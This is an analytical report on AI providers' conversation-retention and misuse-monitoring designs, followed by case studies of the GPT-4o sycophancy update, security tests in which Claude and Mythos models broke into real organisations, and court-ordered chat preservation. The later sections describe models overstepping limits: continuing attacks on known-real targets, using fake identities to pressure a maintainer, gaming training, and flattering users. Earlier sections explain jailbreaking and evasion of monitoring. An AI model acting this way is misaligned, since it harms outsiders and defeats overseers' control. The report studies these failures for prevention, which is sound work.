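Safety software that checks each request as it arrives, without storing anything, can miss an attack split across several conversations. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* includes an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters. Somebody asks about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later conversation asks about remote access or which security tools might detect it. Either question could come from a researcher, but together they may point to a cyberattack.

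Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping that one will work. Stolen logins are also hard to catch, because a thief's requests may look ordinary until somebody compares them with the account owner's usual activity.

Linking a user's requests helps to identify attackers. Suppose one user in 10,000 is planning an attack, and an attacker is four times as likely as an honest user to ask a certain kind of question. After one such question, the chance that the user is an attacker is about 1 in 2,500. After five, if each adds independent evidence, it is about 1 in 11. That is high enough to investigate, but about ten of every eleven users flagged this way would be honest, so somebody should read the conversations before closing an account. Companies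 disagreed most about who should do this.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

The rule took effect on 9 June, with the launch of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It applies to models that Anthropic's *Covered Models* defines as substantially more capable than earlier ones and posing a higher risk if misused. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) notes that the rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements and that customers couldn't opt out. They could keep zero retention only by staying with other Claude models.

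By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the stored conversations. If automated systems flag one as potentially harmful, a small group of approved reviewers can open it. A log they can't alter records each time they do. Anthropic deletes conversations after 30 days unless its systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them. Anthropic says it doesn't use the conversations to train models.

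The rule bases data collection on what the model can do, which is a crude way to choose whose conversations to store. A model's hacking ability is a good reason to watch for hackers, but Anthropic also stores the conversations of an accountant who asks the same model to check a spreadsheet. It could have stored only the sessions that its real-time filters flagged. According to Forrester, Anthropic said at launch that these filters diverted fewer than 5% of sessions to a weaker model. Storing only those sessions would have cut the number of stored sessions by more than 95%, but it would have missed attacks in which every request looks harmless, and those attacks were the main reason for the rule.

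The rule also affected customers who use Claude through a cloud provider. On Bedrock, Amazon Web Services' (AWS) platform for AI models, customers first had to switch on data sharing with the model's provider. Three days later, AWS withdrew both models at Anthropic's request because of a US export-control directive. InfoQ (2026) advised teams that had switched on sharing for a whole account to restore zero retention, since the permission could stay on after access to the models ended.

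The models later returned, and AWS has since narrowed the arrangement. For Fable 5.1, AWS stores the conversations itself for up to 30 days, and Amazon's staff may review them, but customers don't have to share them with Anthropic. If a customer has set its account to zero retention and calls a model that requires storage, AWS blocks the request, so a developer can't start storing conversations by accident when switching to a newer model.

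Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that many customers in regulated industries objected to the retention requirement and that Microsoft restricted internal use of the models. Willing also writes that storing such data violates the GDPR. That is too strong, because the GDPR lets a company use an outside provider to store personal data if it has a legal ground and a suitable contract. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* gives a more practical explanation for the objections. A bank that added Anthropic to the companies holding its data would have to notify its own customers, rework contracts and satisfy internal rules on sensitive material.

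Anthropic had predicted in an August risk report, quoted by Axios, that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't follow. Collecting too much data usually does a company little harm, but here Anthropic was risking sales. That makes its safety motive more believable, though it doesn't show that Anthropic needed 30 days of conversations or had to hold them itself.

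### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026) previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. OpenAI's software still checks each request separately. The customer then keeps the conversation on infrastructure it controls. In a second version, then still in development, OpenAI stores the conversation encrypted and the customer holds the keys.

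Automated systems then examine related conversations together. They look for people who keep probing the safeguards, accounts that work together, and AI agents that carry on after a user has told them to stop. If the systems find a problem, the customer receives a full alert. OpenAI receives only the problem's category and severity, which it uses to decide whether to act against the account. Its staff can't read the conversations unless the customer shares them, for example to appeal.

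"Zero data retention" here means that OpenAI has no copy its staff can read, although the customer may have one. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), says a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it keeps some information. He thinks the design is feasible and the hard part is verifying it.

OpenAI's software presumably has to decrypt encrypted conversations to examine them, and customers need to know that no employee can decrypt them too. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that outsiders couldn't check this until OpenAI published a technical white paper, which it had promised for September.

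Some of the technology for checking such claims exists. Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, discusses two examples in *Improving Safety with Privacy*. Confidential computing processes data in a protected part of a chip, and remote attestation lets an outsider confirm what software is running there. The difficulties Tetali lists include software updates, appeals and incidents. Updates are a problem because a customer who has checked one version has to check or trust the next one too.

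### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced its own alternative on 1 September. The company's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says more than 100 customers, including large US banks, helped with the design. The alternative opened to eligible customers as a public beta on 23 November, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026).

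The customer provides storage in its own Amazon or Google cloud account, sets the access rules and supplies the encryption keys. Each request still passes through Anthropic's real-time filters. According to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), the system then writes an encrypted record to the customer's storage, and this record may include the prompt, the answer and the model's reasoning. Anthropic and its cloud partners say they keep no copy after the transfer.

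Software then searches the records for patterns. Jon Turow, Anthropic's head of safeguards for its most advanced models, told Metz that this happens in occasional 15-minute scans (*Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*). For customers who reach Claude through Bedrock or Google's cloud, the cloud provider runs the safeguards and keeps the data within its own environment.

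If a scan finds something suspicious, the software creates an alert called a "Safety Case". Abdullahi reports in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that the alert lists the harm category, the case status and the IDs of the flagged transcripts, but contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team investigates and reports back. Anthropic also receives an alert and some monitoring metadata, but it can't open the conversations.

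Exame reports that the customer's own staff are supposed to review the flagged transcripts but can't read the encrypted safety records directly, so it is unclear how they would do the review. They may have to find the same conversations in the company's ordinary logs. If so, the company would keep two copies, one for the scanner and one for its investigators.

On Anthropic's own platform, the beta covers requests through the main programming interface, but it doesn't automatically cover uploaded files, batch job results or sessions with Anthropic's managed agents. An agent session can contain far more confidential material than a chat, so customers should check what is covered before relying on the new storage arrangement.

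### The rule is still in force

Anthropic did not drop its retention requirement, although the headline of Willing's article says it did. In late November, Anthropic's list of Covered Models still set a default retention period of at least 30 days, and Anthropic had added Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to the list on 9 November. The Stack described the September announcement more accurately, as a change in where customers store the data that Anthropic's systems monitor.

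The table shows the three arrangements for business customers who used Fable in late November.

| Arrangement | Who can use it | Where the conversations are | Who reviews possible misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | All business customers | With Anthropic or the cloud provider, for at least 30 days by default | Automated systems, then approved staff |
| Temporary zero retention | Eligible customers, mainly for internal applications | Nowhere with the provider after processing | Real-time filters only |
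| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (beta) | Eligible customers | In the customer's cloud account, for 30 days | Automated systems, then the customer's staff |

Anthropic describes the temporary exemption as a transition to the new system and can withdraw it, for instance after misuse. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* gives 31 December 2026 as the end date for AWS customers, after which AWS will store all their traffic for up to 30 days. A bank that assumed the storage rule had been dropped could find in January 2027 that AWS was storing its conversations.

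The rollout was also incomplete, with support for Microsoft's Foundry platform still to come. On 2 December, Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) announced that customers could run Claude inside their own data centres. This goes further than moving the logs, because the customer also houses the computers that process the conversations.

### How much data builds up

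The amount of stored data is easy to estimate if traffic is steady:

stored conversations = conversations per day × days kept

A bank whose staff and customers have 20,000 conversations a day would store 600,000 under a 30-day rule and 140,000 under a seven-day rule. Agents can add much more stored text without adding many conversations, because one coding session may include hundreds of files.

The bank can keep flagged conversations longer. If the system flagged one conversation in 1,000 and the bank kept those for a year, it would have about 7,300 by year's end. This is a small share of the total, but a leak could make thousands of mostly honest people look like suspects.

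Shorter retention helps most against a quick theft. A hacker who copies the whole store once gets 600,000 conversations under the 30-day rule, and 77% fewer under the seven-day rule. But a hacker who goes unnoticed for another 60 days can also copy every new conversation, for a total of 1.8 million under the 30-day rule and 1.34 million under the seven-day rule, a reduction of only 26%. The bank therefore needs to detect intruders quickly as well as delete old records.

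Longer retention makes it harder for attackers to hide by spreading out their requests. Suppose the software raises an alert when it finds ten related requests within the retention period, and an attack needs 40. With seven-day retention, an attacker could stay below the limit and finish in about 30 days. With 30-day retention, the same attack would take about 130 days. The extra time gives defenders a chance to fix the flaw, although a patient attacker could still succeed.

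Help Net Security observes that Anthropic hasn't argued for 30 days specifically, and hasn't said how much of that period its software examines at once. Anthropic could make a better case by publishing how long past attacks lasted. If nearly all took less than ten days from the first suspicious request to the last, it would be hard to justify storing everyone's conversations for 30 days. These figures would leave out attacks that were too slow for Anthropic to notice, so it might add a margin to the storage period.

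### Whether the less intrusive designs work as well

The 30-day rule was necessary only if no less intrusive design would have worked equally well. OpenAI previewed a less intrusive design 71 days after Anthropic's rule took effect, and Anthropic announced its own after 84 days. This suggests that long-term monitoring was possible without the developer holding the conversations itself. But the announcements don't show that either design was ready to use. Anthropic took 167 days to get from the rule to a public beta, and until then it may have had nothing equally effective to offer.

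Anthropic might reply that nobody had to use Fable 5 in the meantime. That is a reasonable defence of the rule as a temporary measure, particularly for companies that could stay with an older model. The defence is weaker if Anthropic could have developed the alternative before launch, since it chose the release date.

The temporary exemption also weakens the claim that retention is essential. From September, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with only real-time safeguards. It may have trusted these customers more than others, but it had warned that criminals steal enterprise customers' logins, and an exempt company's logins can be stolen as easily as any other's. According to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, Anthropic had also decided not to impose the rule on the latest version of its Opus model. Anthropic seems to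 have accepted some extra risk to keep customers, which may have been the right choice, but it means that calling retention "essential" was an overstatement.

Neither company's announcement shows that the new designs detect misuse as well as the old one. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* claims that Enterprise Frontier Safeguards offers "complete privacy" and state-of-the-art protection against misuse, but a company could make the same claim whether the system caught 50% or 95% of attacks.

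Customers who store and review their own conversations will probably miss some attacks that central storage would catch. Anthropic's reviewers can learn from attacks on many customers, while a bank's security team may rarely see one. An attack can also target several organisations. Anthropic's September threat report describes one against about 50, in which an AI agent gave tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. If an attacker used logins stolen from five companies, each company's records might contain only a fifth of the evidence. Anthropic promises monitoring across accounts, but doesn't specify whether those accounts can belong to different customers.

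A customer may also be the attacker. If a criminal gang registered a company and passed the eligibility check, the Safety Case would go to the gang. Anthropic would still receive its own alert and could close the account, but its staff couldn't read the conversations to confirm what had happened.

On the other hand, the bank's own staff may judge some alerts better. They know whether an employee had permission to test a server, which an outsider may not be able to tell from the transcript. The new system may also bring more traffic under long-term monitoring, because some companies that rejected the June rule will accept this one. A slightly less sensitive system could catch more attacks overall if many more customers used it.

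Anthropic could settle much of this by having red teamers simulate attacks, some within one account and others spread over several customers, and running the old and new systems on each. It would need about 196 attacks for each system to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the detection rate from 90% to 80%, by the same formula as for a bias test. It should also compare false alarms and how long each system takes to detect an attack. The tests could use invented companies and conversations, so they wouldn't require personal data.

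### What changes when the customer holds the logs

Having customers store the conversations mainly changes who is responsible for the data. Gogia describes OpenAI's plan as leaving the case with the customer and the alert with the provider. The customer has to investigate alerts, protect the records and pay for storage. Turow expects the storage fees to be "immaterial", so staff time is likely to be the larger expense. If a system flags 0.1% of a bank's 20,000 daily conversations and each flagged conversation takes 15 minutes to review, the bank needs five hours of skilled work every day.

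False alarms can also pressure customers to give up privacy. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* notes that OpenAI gave few details about how it would handle them. OpenAI may restrict an account after seeing only a category and a severity rating. The customer can appeal by sharing the conversation, but a law firm might then have to choose between losing access for a while and disclosing a client's confidential information, which the system was meant to protect.

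The records remain exposed to hackers, careless employees and, in some cases, court orders to preserve them. The customer's storage could be less secure than Anthropic's. A large bank may protect its cloud account well, but a smaller firm might leave its account open to the internet by mistake. Metadata can be revealing too. An alert that a drug company's account triggered a biological weapons filter could damage the company even if its work was harmless.

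Customer storage also doesn't hide a conversation from the provider's computers while the model is answering. In November, according to Metz, OpenAI was testing "private inference", which would hide prompts and answers from the company during processing. But any misuse detector would then have to run inside the protected system, where the provider's staff couldn't easily see why it had made a mistake.

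The benefit to the people described in the data is limited. If a bank customer mentions a divorce to a chatbot, one fewer organisation holds the conversation. But the conversation still exists for 30 days, and the bank still needs a reason under the GDPR to keep it. If seven days would have been enough, storing the conversation with the bank instead of Anthropic doesn't satisfy data minimisation.

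### Consumers and small businesses

People with ordinary consumer accounts can't use any of these alternatives. Zero retention never applied to ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans, and Axios reports that Private Safety Processing doesn't cover them either. Anthropic's June rule didn't change its consumer plans, because the company already stored conversations from them.

Some of the difference makes sense because a consumer has no security team to investigate an alert, and alerting the account's owner could warn an attacker. Anthropic or OpenAI may therefore need to review some consumer conversations itself. But this doesn't explain why a consumer's harmless conversations should have weaker protection than a company's. People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and marriages, which can be far more sensitive than an employer's sales figures.

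Small businesses are in between. Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, the request page for the new system, says that applying doesn't guarantee access. Even an eligible business needs a cloud account and somebody to manage the keys and alerts. A therapist who works alone may handle information as private as a hospital's but be unable to meet these requirements.

Providers could offer these users more protection without giving them an alert queue. OpenAI's plan to store encrypted conversations could work for consumers if a user's phone held the key and only the automated detector could use it. Users who lost their phones might also lose their chat history, and a criminal could delete the key to stop an investigation. A simpler first step would be to give consumers the access limits Anthropic promised businesses in June, under which staff can open only flagged conversations and a permanent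 log records each time they do.

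## Failures from thin testing, unsafe testing and excess data

Consumers get the weakest protection for their stored conversations, and they were also the ones affected when OpenAI released a badly tested ChatGPT update in April 2025. OpenAI later published what its testers had noticed before the release, so the public can see where the decision went wrong. In other cases from 2025 and 2026, the testing itself harmed outsiders, or data reached people no one had in mind when the company collected it.

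### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tended to please users even when this made its advice worse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT gave affirmations celebrating hunger to somebody who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for them.

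OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began withdrawing the update on Monday 28 April. The withdrawal took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a rare kind of bad advice could have reached many of them.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One of them used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal, a score used in training to make some kinds of answer more likely. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

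Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of skills such as maths and coding, as well as safety tests. It also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and OpenAI compared their reactions with other people's. The results generally looked good. Some experienced staff who tried the model felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the users in the A/B test seemed to like it.

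OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk and its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots. The safety tests that could stop a launch mostly checked for misuse by malicious users, but here the product was giving bad advice to people who had asked for help in good faith.

The A/B test measured whether people liked the answers, so running it on ten times as many users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. A small test for harmful flattery might have been enough to prevent the mistake. Suppose the old version flattered people into bad decisions in 5% of test conversations and the new one did so in 15%. By the formula for comparing two groups in a bias test, OpenAI would have needed about 140 conversations with each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Its staff could have invented all of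 these conversations, so the test would have required no personal data.

OpenAI should also have given the testers' doubts more weight. Users already had a working version of GPT-4o and would have lost little by waiting another week. If OpenAI thought a bad release would do 20 times as much damage as a week's delay, it should have waited unless it was at least 95% sure the update was safe. A few testers' unease is weak evidence, but it could easily leave OpenAI less than 95% sure.

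Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* concludes that OpenAI released the update prematurely. That seems right, but OpenAI doesn't mention a deadline, and it describes completing its review but giving too much weight to the wrong result. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* claims that the testers had been told to focus on tone and style, while OpenAI says only that some of them were more concerned about the change in tone. If OpenAI did give that instruction, it narrowed the only test open-ended enough to catch the problem.

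OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' judgment. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and sometimes let volunteers try a model early and comment on it. Volunteers can use comments to explain what is wrong with an answer, which they can't do with a thumbs-up.

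### Security tests that reached real organisations

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in a security test had broken out of a closed environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. In response, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The six runs affected three organisations. Anthropic at first reached two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

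Claude's task in the tests was to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The test environment belonged to Irregular, an outside partner, and neither Irregular nor Anthropic knew about the fault.

On 9 September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident that had happened in January. Its first search had missed some of the test runs with internet access. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to cybersecurity, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of an internet connection. The review found no further incidents of similar severity.

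The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a separate incident in July after deliberately giving Mythos 5 internet access. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the model tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake identities to pressure the person who ran it.

| Model and test | Effect outside the test | Response to signs that the target was real |
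|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6, Anthropic | Broke into third parties' systems | Had been unable to abort its task |
| Opus 4.7, Anthropic | Copied a company's user data and deleted records | Recognised the company as real and continued |
| Mythos 5, Anthropic | Released malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems | Kept describing its surroundings as simulated |
| Internal research model, Anthropic | Broke into one company's application | Stopped after concluding that the target was real |
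| Mythos 5, AISI | Attempted to attack a software project, without success | Continued despite recognising that it could harm a real person |

Developers already had good reason to check whether agents could escape their test environments. In May 2026, METR had published a report on AI agents inside large developers. It documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, including some escapes from closed test environments, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

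Containment failed first in Anthropic's tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Somebody could probably have found the fault beforehand by trying to open an outside web page from inside the environment. This check would have taken a few minutes and required no personal data.

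Monitoring should have caught the problems that the configuration didn't prevent. The runs in the four incidents lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours, so Anthropic would have had several chances to stop them even if it had checked only once an hour. It monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A random 1% sample of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six that caused harm, and a 10% sample would have had only a 47% chance.

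### Why more of the same tests would have made things worse

Running the same exercises more often would have given the models more opportunities to attack outsiders. A high risk tier is normally a strong reason for more testing, but not when a test can reach people who never agreed to take part. Whoever decides how much to test should weigh the possible harm to those people along with computing costs and staff time.

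A different test in a truly sealed environment might have exposed the problem before anyone got hurt. Anthropic had never tested a model on a security exercise that had mixed signs of whether it was real and no solution within the permitted area. When it built such a test after the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. At that rate, two runs would have had a 96% chance of revealing the tendency. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 acted similarly in roughly 30% of runs, so nine runs would have been enough for a 95% chance.

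These numbers understate how hard the test would have been to devise in advance, because Anthropic already knew about the incidents when it designed the test. The newer models also took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in the replication, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the 30% figure to real systems. Still, the earlier testing lacked coverage, and another 100,000 runs of the old exercises would have taught Anthropic less than a few runs of the new one.

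In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because Claude had apparently believed that everything it found was part of the exercise. After investigating further, it had concluded by September that the models' reasoning was biased towards believing this despite considerable evidence to the contrary, and that they were reckless in pursuing their task. It admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written.

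Even the research model's decision to stop looks less reassuring than it did in July, because when Anthropic reran the model from points in the transcript, it usually continued the attack. Anthropic could infer very little about the model's normal behavior from the single run in which it stopped.

The revised explanation matters for prevention because clearer instructions would have been enough if the only problem had been a false statement about internet access. Opus 4.7 did become much less likely to attack when Anthropic added signs that nobody had authorised the attack. Mythos 5 was harder to stop. Kumari reports that, in AISI's experiments, it kept trying even after being told repeatedly that its targets were real people with no connection to the test. Developers can't know beforehand which kind of model they have, so they need containment and live monitoring as well as good instructions.

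### What changed, and why the old records helped

Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its internal ones. It built a classifier that blocks an action if a model tries to escape or unexpectedly reaches the internet, then ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with weakened cyber safeguards to commit to new rules. Testers should run exercises without internet access by default, verify this each time, monitor the model live and check that each exercise has a solution, since a model that can't complete its task may look for a solution outside the permitted area.

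The rules also change how testers describe the limits on a model. Testers should tell the model not to access the internet, rather than tell it that it has no access. If the connection turns out to be open, the instruction still makes sense, but a model that was told it had no access may doubt that anything it finds is real.

Both sets of tests at Anthropic had resumed by 31 August. OpenAI, which had also introduced stricter safeguards, still had a significant number of workloads on hold in August until it could move them to more secure environments. Fortune (2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, who welcomed the pauses but wanted predictable, verifiable rules instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down. His criticism seems fair, because a company that decides after each accident how long to stop has a commercial reason to choose a short pause.

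Independent investigation would help with the related problem of companies judging their own failures. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, Anthropic engaged METR for an initial eight weeks. Anthropic's employees could share confidential information, and METR could see transcripts from outside the incident period. This access matters because Anthropic found the fourth incident only after it began assembling transcripts for METR.

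Less data would not have prevented any of these attacks, and deleting the test records early would have hidden them. Anthropic found the January incident in August. If it had erased every test transcript after 30 days, it would have had no record of that run or of the earliest incidents it disclosed in July, which dated from April. Most test transcripts describe invented companies, so keeping them for a year usually doesn't harm anyone's privacy. But transcripts of runs that reached real systems may contain the victims' data and need restricted access.

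### The order to keep deleted chats

User conversations are much riskier to keep, partly because a company may lose control over when to delete them. The New York Times and other publishers sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, and ChatGPT's answers might show whether it had reproduced their articles. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang discussed OpenAI's deletion of those answers with the parties in January 2025. On 13 May, she ordered OpenAI to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang, 2025).

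The publishers' demand covered chats that users had deleted, as well as content from the API that OpenAI would normally have removed automatically, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Flags Privacy Concerns In NYT Copyright Case*. OpenAI objected that it was far too broad and conflicted with the company's privacy promises. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 26 June, as Gülen (2025), in *NYT lawsuit forces OpenAI to keep 20M ChatGPT chats*, reports. (The headline confuses this order with a later dispute over handing chats to the publishers.)

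OpenAI's obligation to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, according to its *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). A court order of 9 October confirmed the change. Willison's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* (2025) explains that logs already saved under the earlier order remained accessible for the case, and that OpenAI still had to keep data from accounts the Times had flagged.

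The order lasted 136 days. OpenAI's usual policy was to delete unsaved chats after 30 days, so it would have held about 30 days' worth when the order began on 13 May. By the end it could have held 166 days' worth, or about five and a half times as much if traffic was steady. In June, a user who deleted a chat about an illness had good reason to think it would be gone by the end of July.

Neither more testing nor a shorter deletion period would have prevented this. If OpenAI had normally deleted chats after seven days, it would have held fewer old ones on 13 May, but the order would still have applied to every chat from then on. Only a design in which OpenAI never held a readable copy could have protected those users well. The promise failed because OpenAI could tell people how long it planned to keep a deleted chat, but could not guarantee that a court would let it follow that plan.

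### Producing 20 million conversations

The publishers also wanted to examine chats that OpenAI had kept under its ordinary rules, and they obtained a random sample of 20 million. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) dates these chats to between December 2022 and November 2024, so they all predate the preservation order. The sample excluded business, education and API customers, so most of the burden again fell on consumers.

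OpenAI itself had proposed a sample of this size, as the National Law Review (2026) points out. The company later offered to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. In *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025), OpenAI told the public that it was defending some of the most personal data in people's lives.

Wang rejected the narrower search. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026), she relied on three protections for users: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order limiting how the parties could use the material. She also thought that chats without the publishers' content could be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence under US copyright law. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026) reports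 that Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. He found her rulings "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

A small share of all conversations can still include a large share of frequent users. If the sample contained one in every 1,000 conversations, someone who had started 500 would have had a 39% chance of having at least one included. Removing names would not always have hidden who the users were.

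OpenAI later used the full sample itself. Its brief of 23 October says that its expert found 24 verbatim outputs in the 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). The figure comes from one side of a lawsuit and depends on what the expert counted as verbatim. But it supports Wang's view that the other chats were relevant, because calculating a rate requires knowing how many chats contained no copied text.

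The statistics also give some support for a large sample. If the true rate was one in 830,000 chats, a sample of one million would have had about a 30% chance of containing no copied text. The parties would have needed about 2.5 million chats for a 95% chance of finding even one example, and more to estimate the rate well.

A less intrusive search might have worked, though. A neutral expert could have searched all 20 million chats on a secure computer, reported the total and shown both sides only the matches. The publishers had reasons not to trust a search by OpenAI. *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* (Moreno, 2026) reports that in July 2026 they asked the court to punish the company for allegedly deleting chat logs and hiding for two years that it had tools to search for the publishers' content. OpenAI denied violating a preservation order or misrepresenting its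 ability to search. *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026) reports that the proposed penalties could have barred OpenAI from relying on the sample.

In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more output logs from before it introduced a filter against copying (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). On 2 November, the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on whether the court could decide their claims without a full trial (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

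If OpenAI had deleted chats before it had reason to expect a lawsuit, those chats would have stayed private. Once a company expects a lawsuit, it generally has to keep relevant evidence. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, argues in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025) that a company serious about privacy would not have collected so much. He is partly right, but many people want to return to old conversations, and erasing them all after a month would make the product worse. OpenAI could have asked users to choose how long to keep their chats, with a default of perhaps a year.

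### The Mixpanel breach

A breach at one of OpenAI's suppliers in November 2025 exposed data that was less intimate but easier to do without. OpenAI used Mixpanel, an analytics company, to study how developers used the website for its API. SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users' account data* (2025) reports that hackers used a deceptive text message to get into Mixpanel's systems and exported a file that included some OpenAI users' details.

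According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), the file may have contained names, email addresses, approximate locations, account numbers and browser details. It contained no chats, passwords, payment details or government IDs. Mixpanel learned of the attack on 9 November according to OpenAI, or 8 November according to SiliconANGLE. It gave OpenAI the affected data on 25 November, and OpenAI told the public the next day.

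OpenAI first said the breach affected API users. In December, it clarified that some ChatGPT users were also affected, because they had contacted the help centre or logged into the API website. OpenAI says it notified them at the same time as the other affected users. Even so, a ChatGPT user who read only the original announcement could have wrongly concluded that the breach didn't affect them.

The decision failed on necessity. To learn which pages confuse developers, an analyst needs to know that the same person visited five pages and then gave up, but not the person's name or email address. OpenAI could have replaced the names and email addresses with codes and kept the key in-house.

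Replacing names and email addresses with codes would not have kept hackers out of Mixpanel, but it would have removed most of what made the file useful to them. OpenAI warned that criminals could use the names and email addresses to write convincing fake messages. If the file had listed only codes, browsers and approximate locations, they would have had no addresses to send those messages to.

More testing would have been a less reliable remedy than sharing less personal data. Test attacks on OpenAI's models could not have revealed a weakness at Mixpanel. A security review of Mixpanel might have, but a supplier that passes a good review can still be breached if one employee falls for a fake message. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and said that it was raising its security requirements for all suppliers. Both steps are sensible, but neither settles whether the next supplier needs people's names.

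### Warnings, haste and cheap storage

Automated monitors at Anthropic flagged some training exercises that a model could pass by cheating, but human reviewers wrongly dismissed the warnings, so flawed exercises stayed in training for longer. Anthropic suspects that flaws like these contributed to its models' recklessness, although it has not found a definite cause. OpenAI had the opposite problem with its GPT-4o update, whose release could suggest that companies should trust experienced people over measurements.

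A better rule is to find out what caused a warning before dismissing it. OpenAI could have asked the uneasy testers for ten replies that bothered them and then checked how often the new version produced similar ones. The check could have taken a day. Anthropic did something like this in February 2026, when it noticed an unreleased model, Mythos Preview, gaming its training. It discarded three days of training, changed the exercises and continued from an earlier version.

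Haste seems to have done more damage in the work before a release than on the launch date. By spring 2026, Anthropic was creating training exercises faster than it could vet them. In April it stopped all changes to the exercises for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. Anthropic also wanted to disclose the break-ins quickly. That was a good reason to publish in July, but it was also why the first search missed some transcripts and the first explanation was too favourable to the models.

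There is less evidence about motives in the data cases. OpenAI has not explained why Mixpanel needed names, but it most likely sent them because doing so cost almost nothing. Storing another million chats is also cheap, unless a court orders a search of them or a hacker copies them. A company can counter this incentive to collect too much by charging the team that wants a field of data for protecting it, or at least by requiring that team to ask for it again every year.

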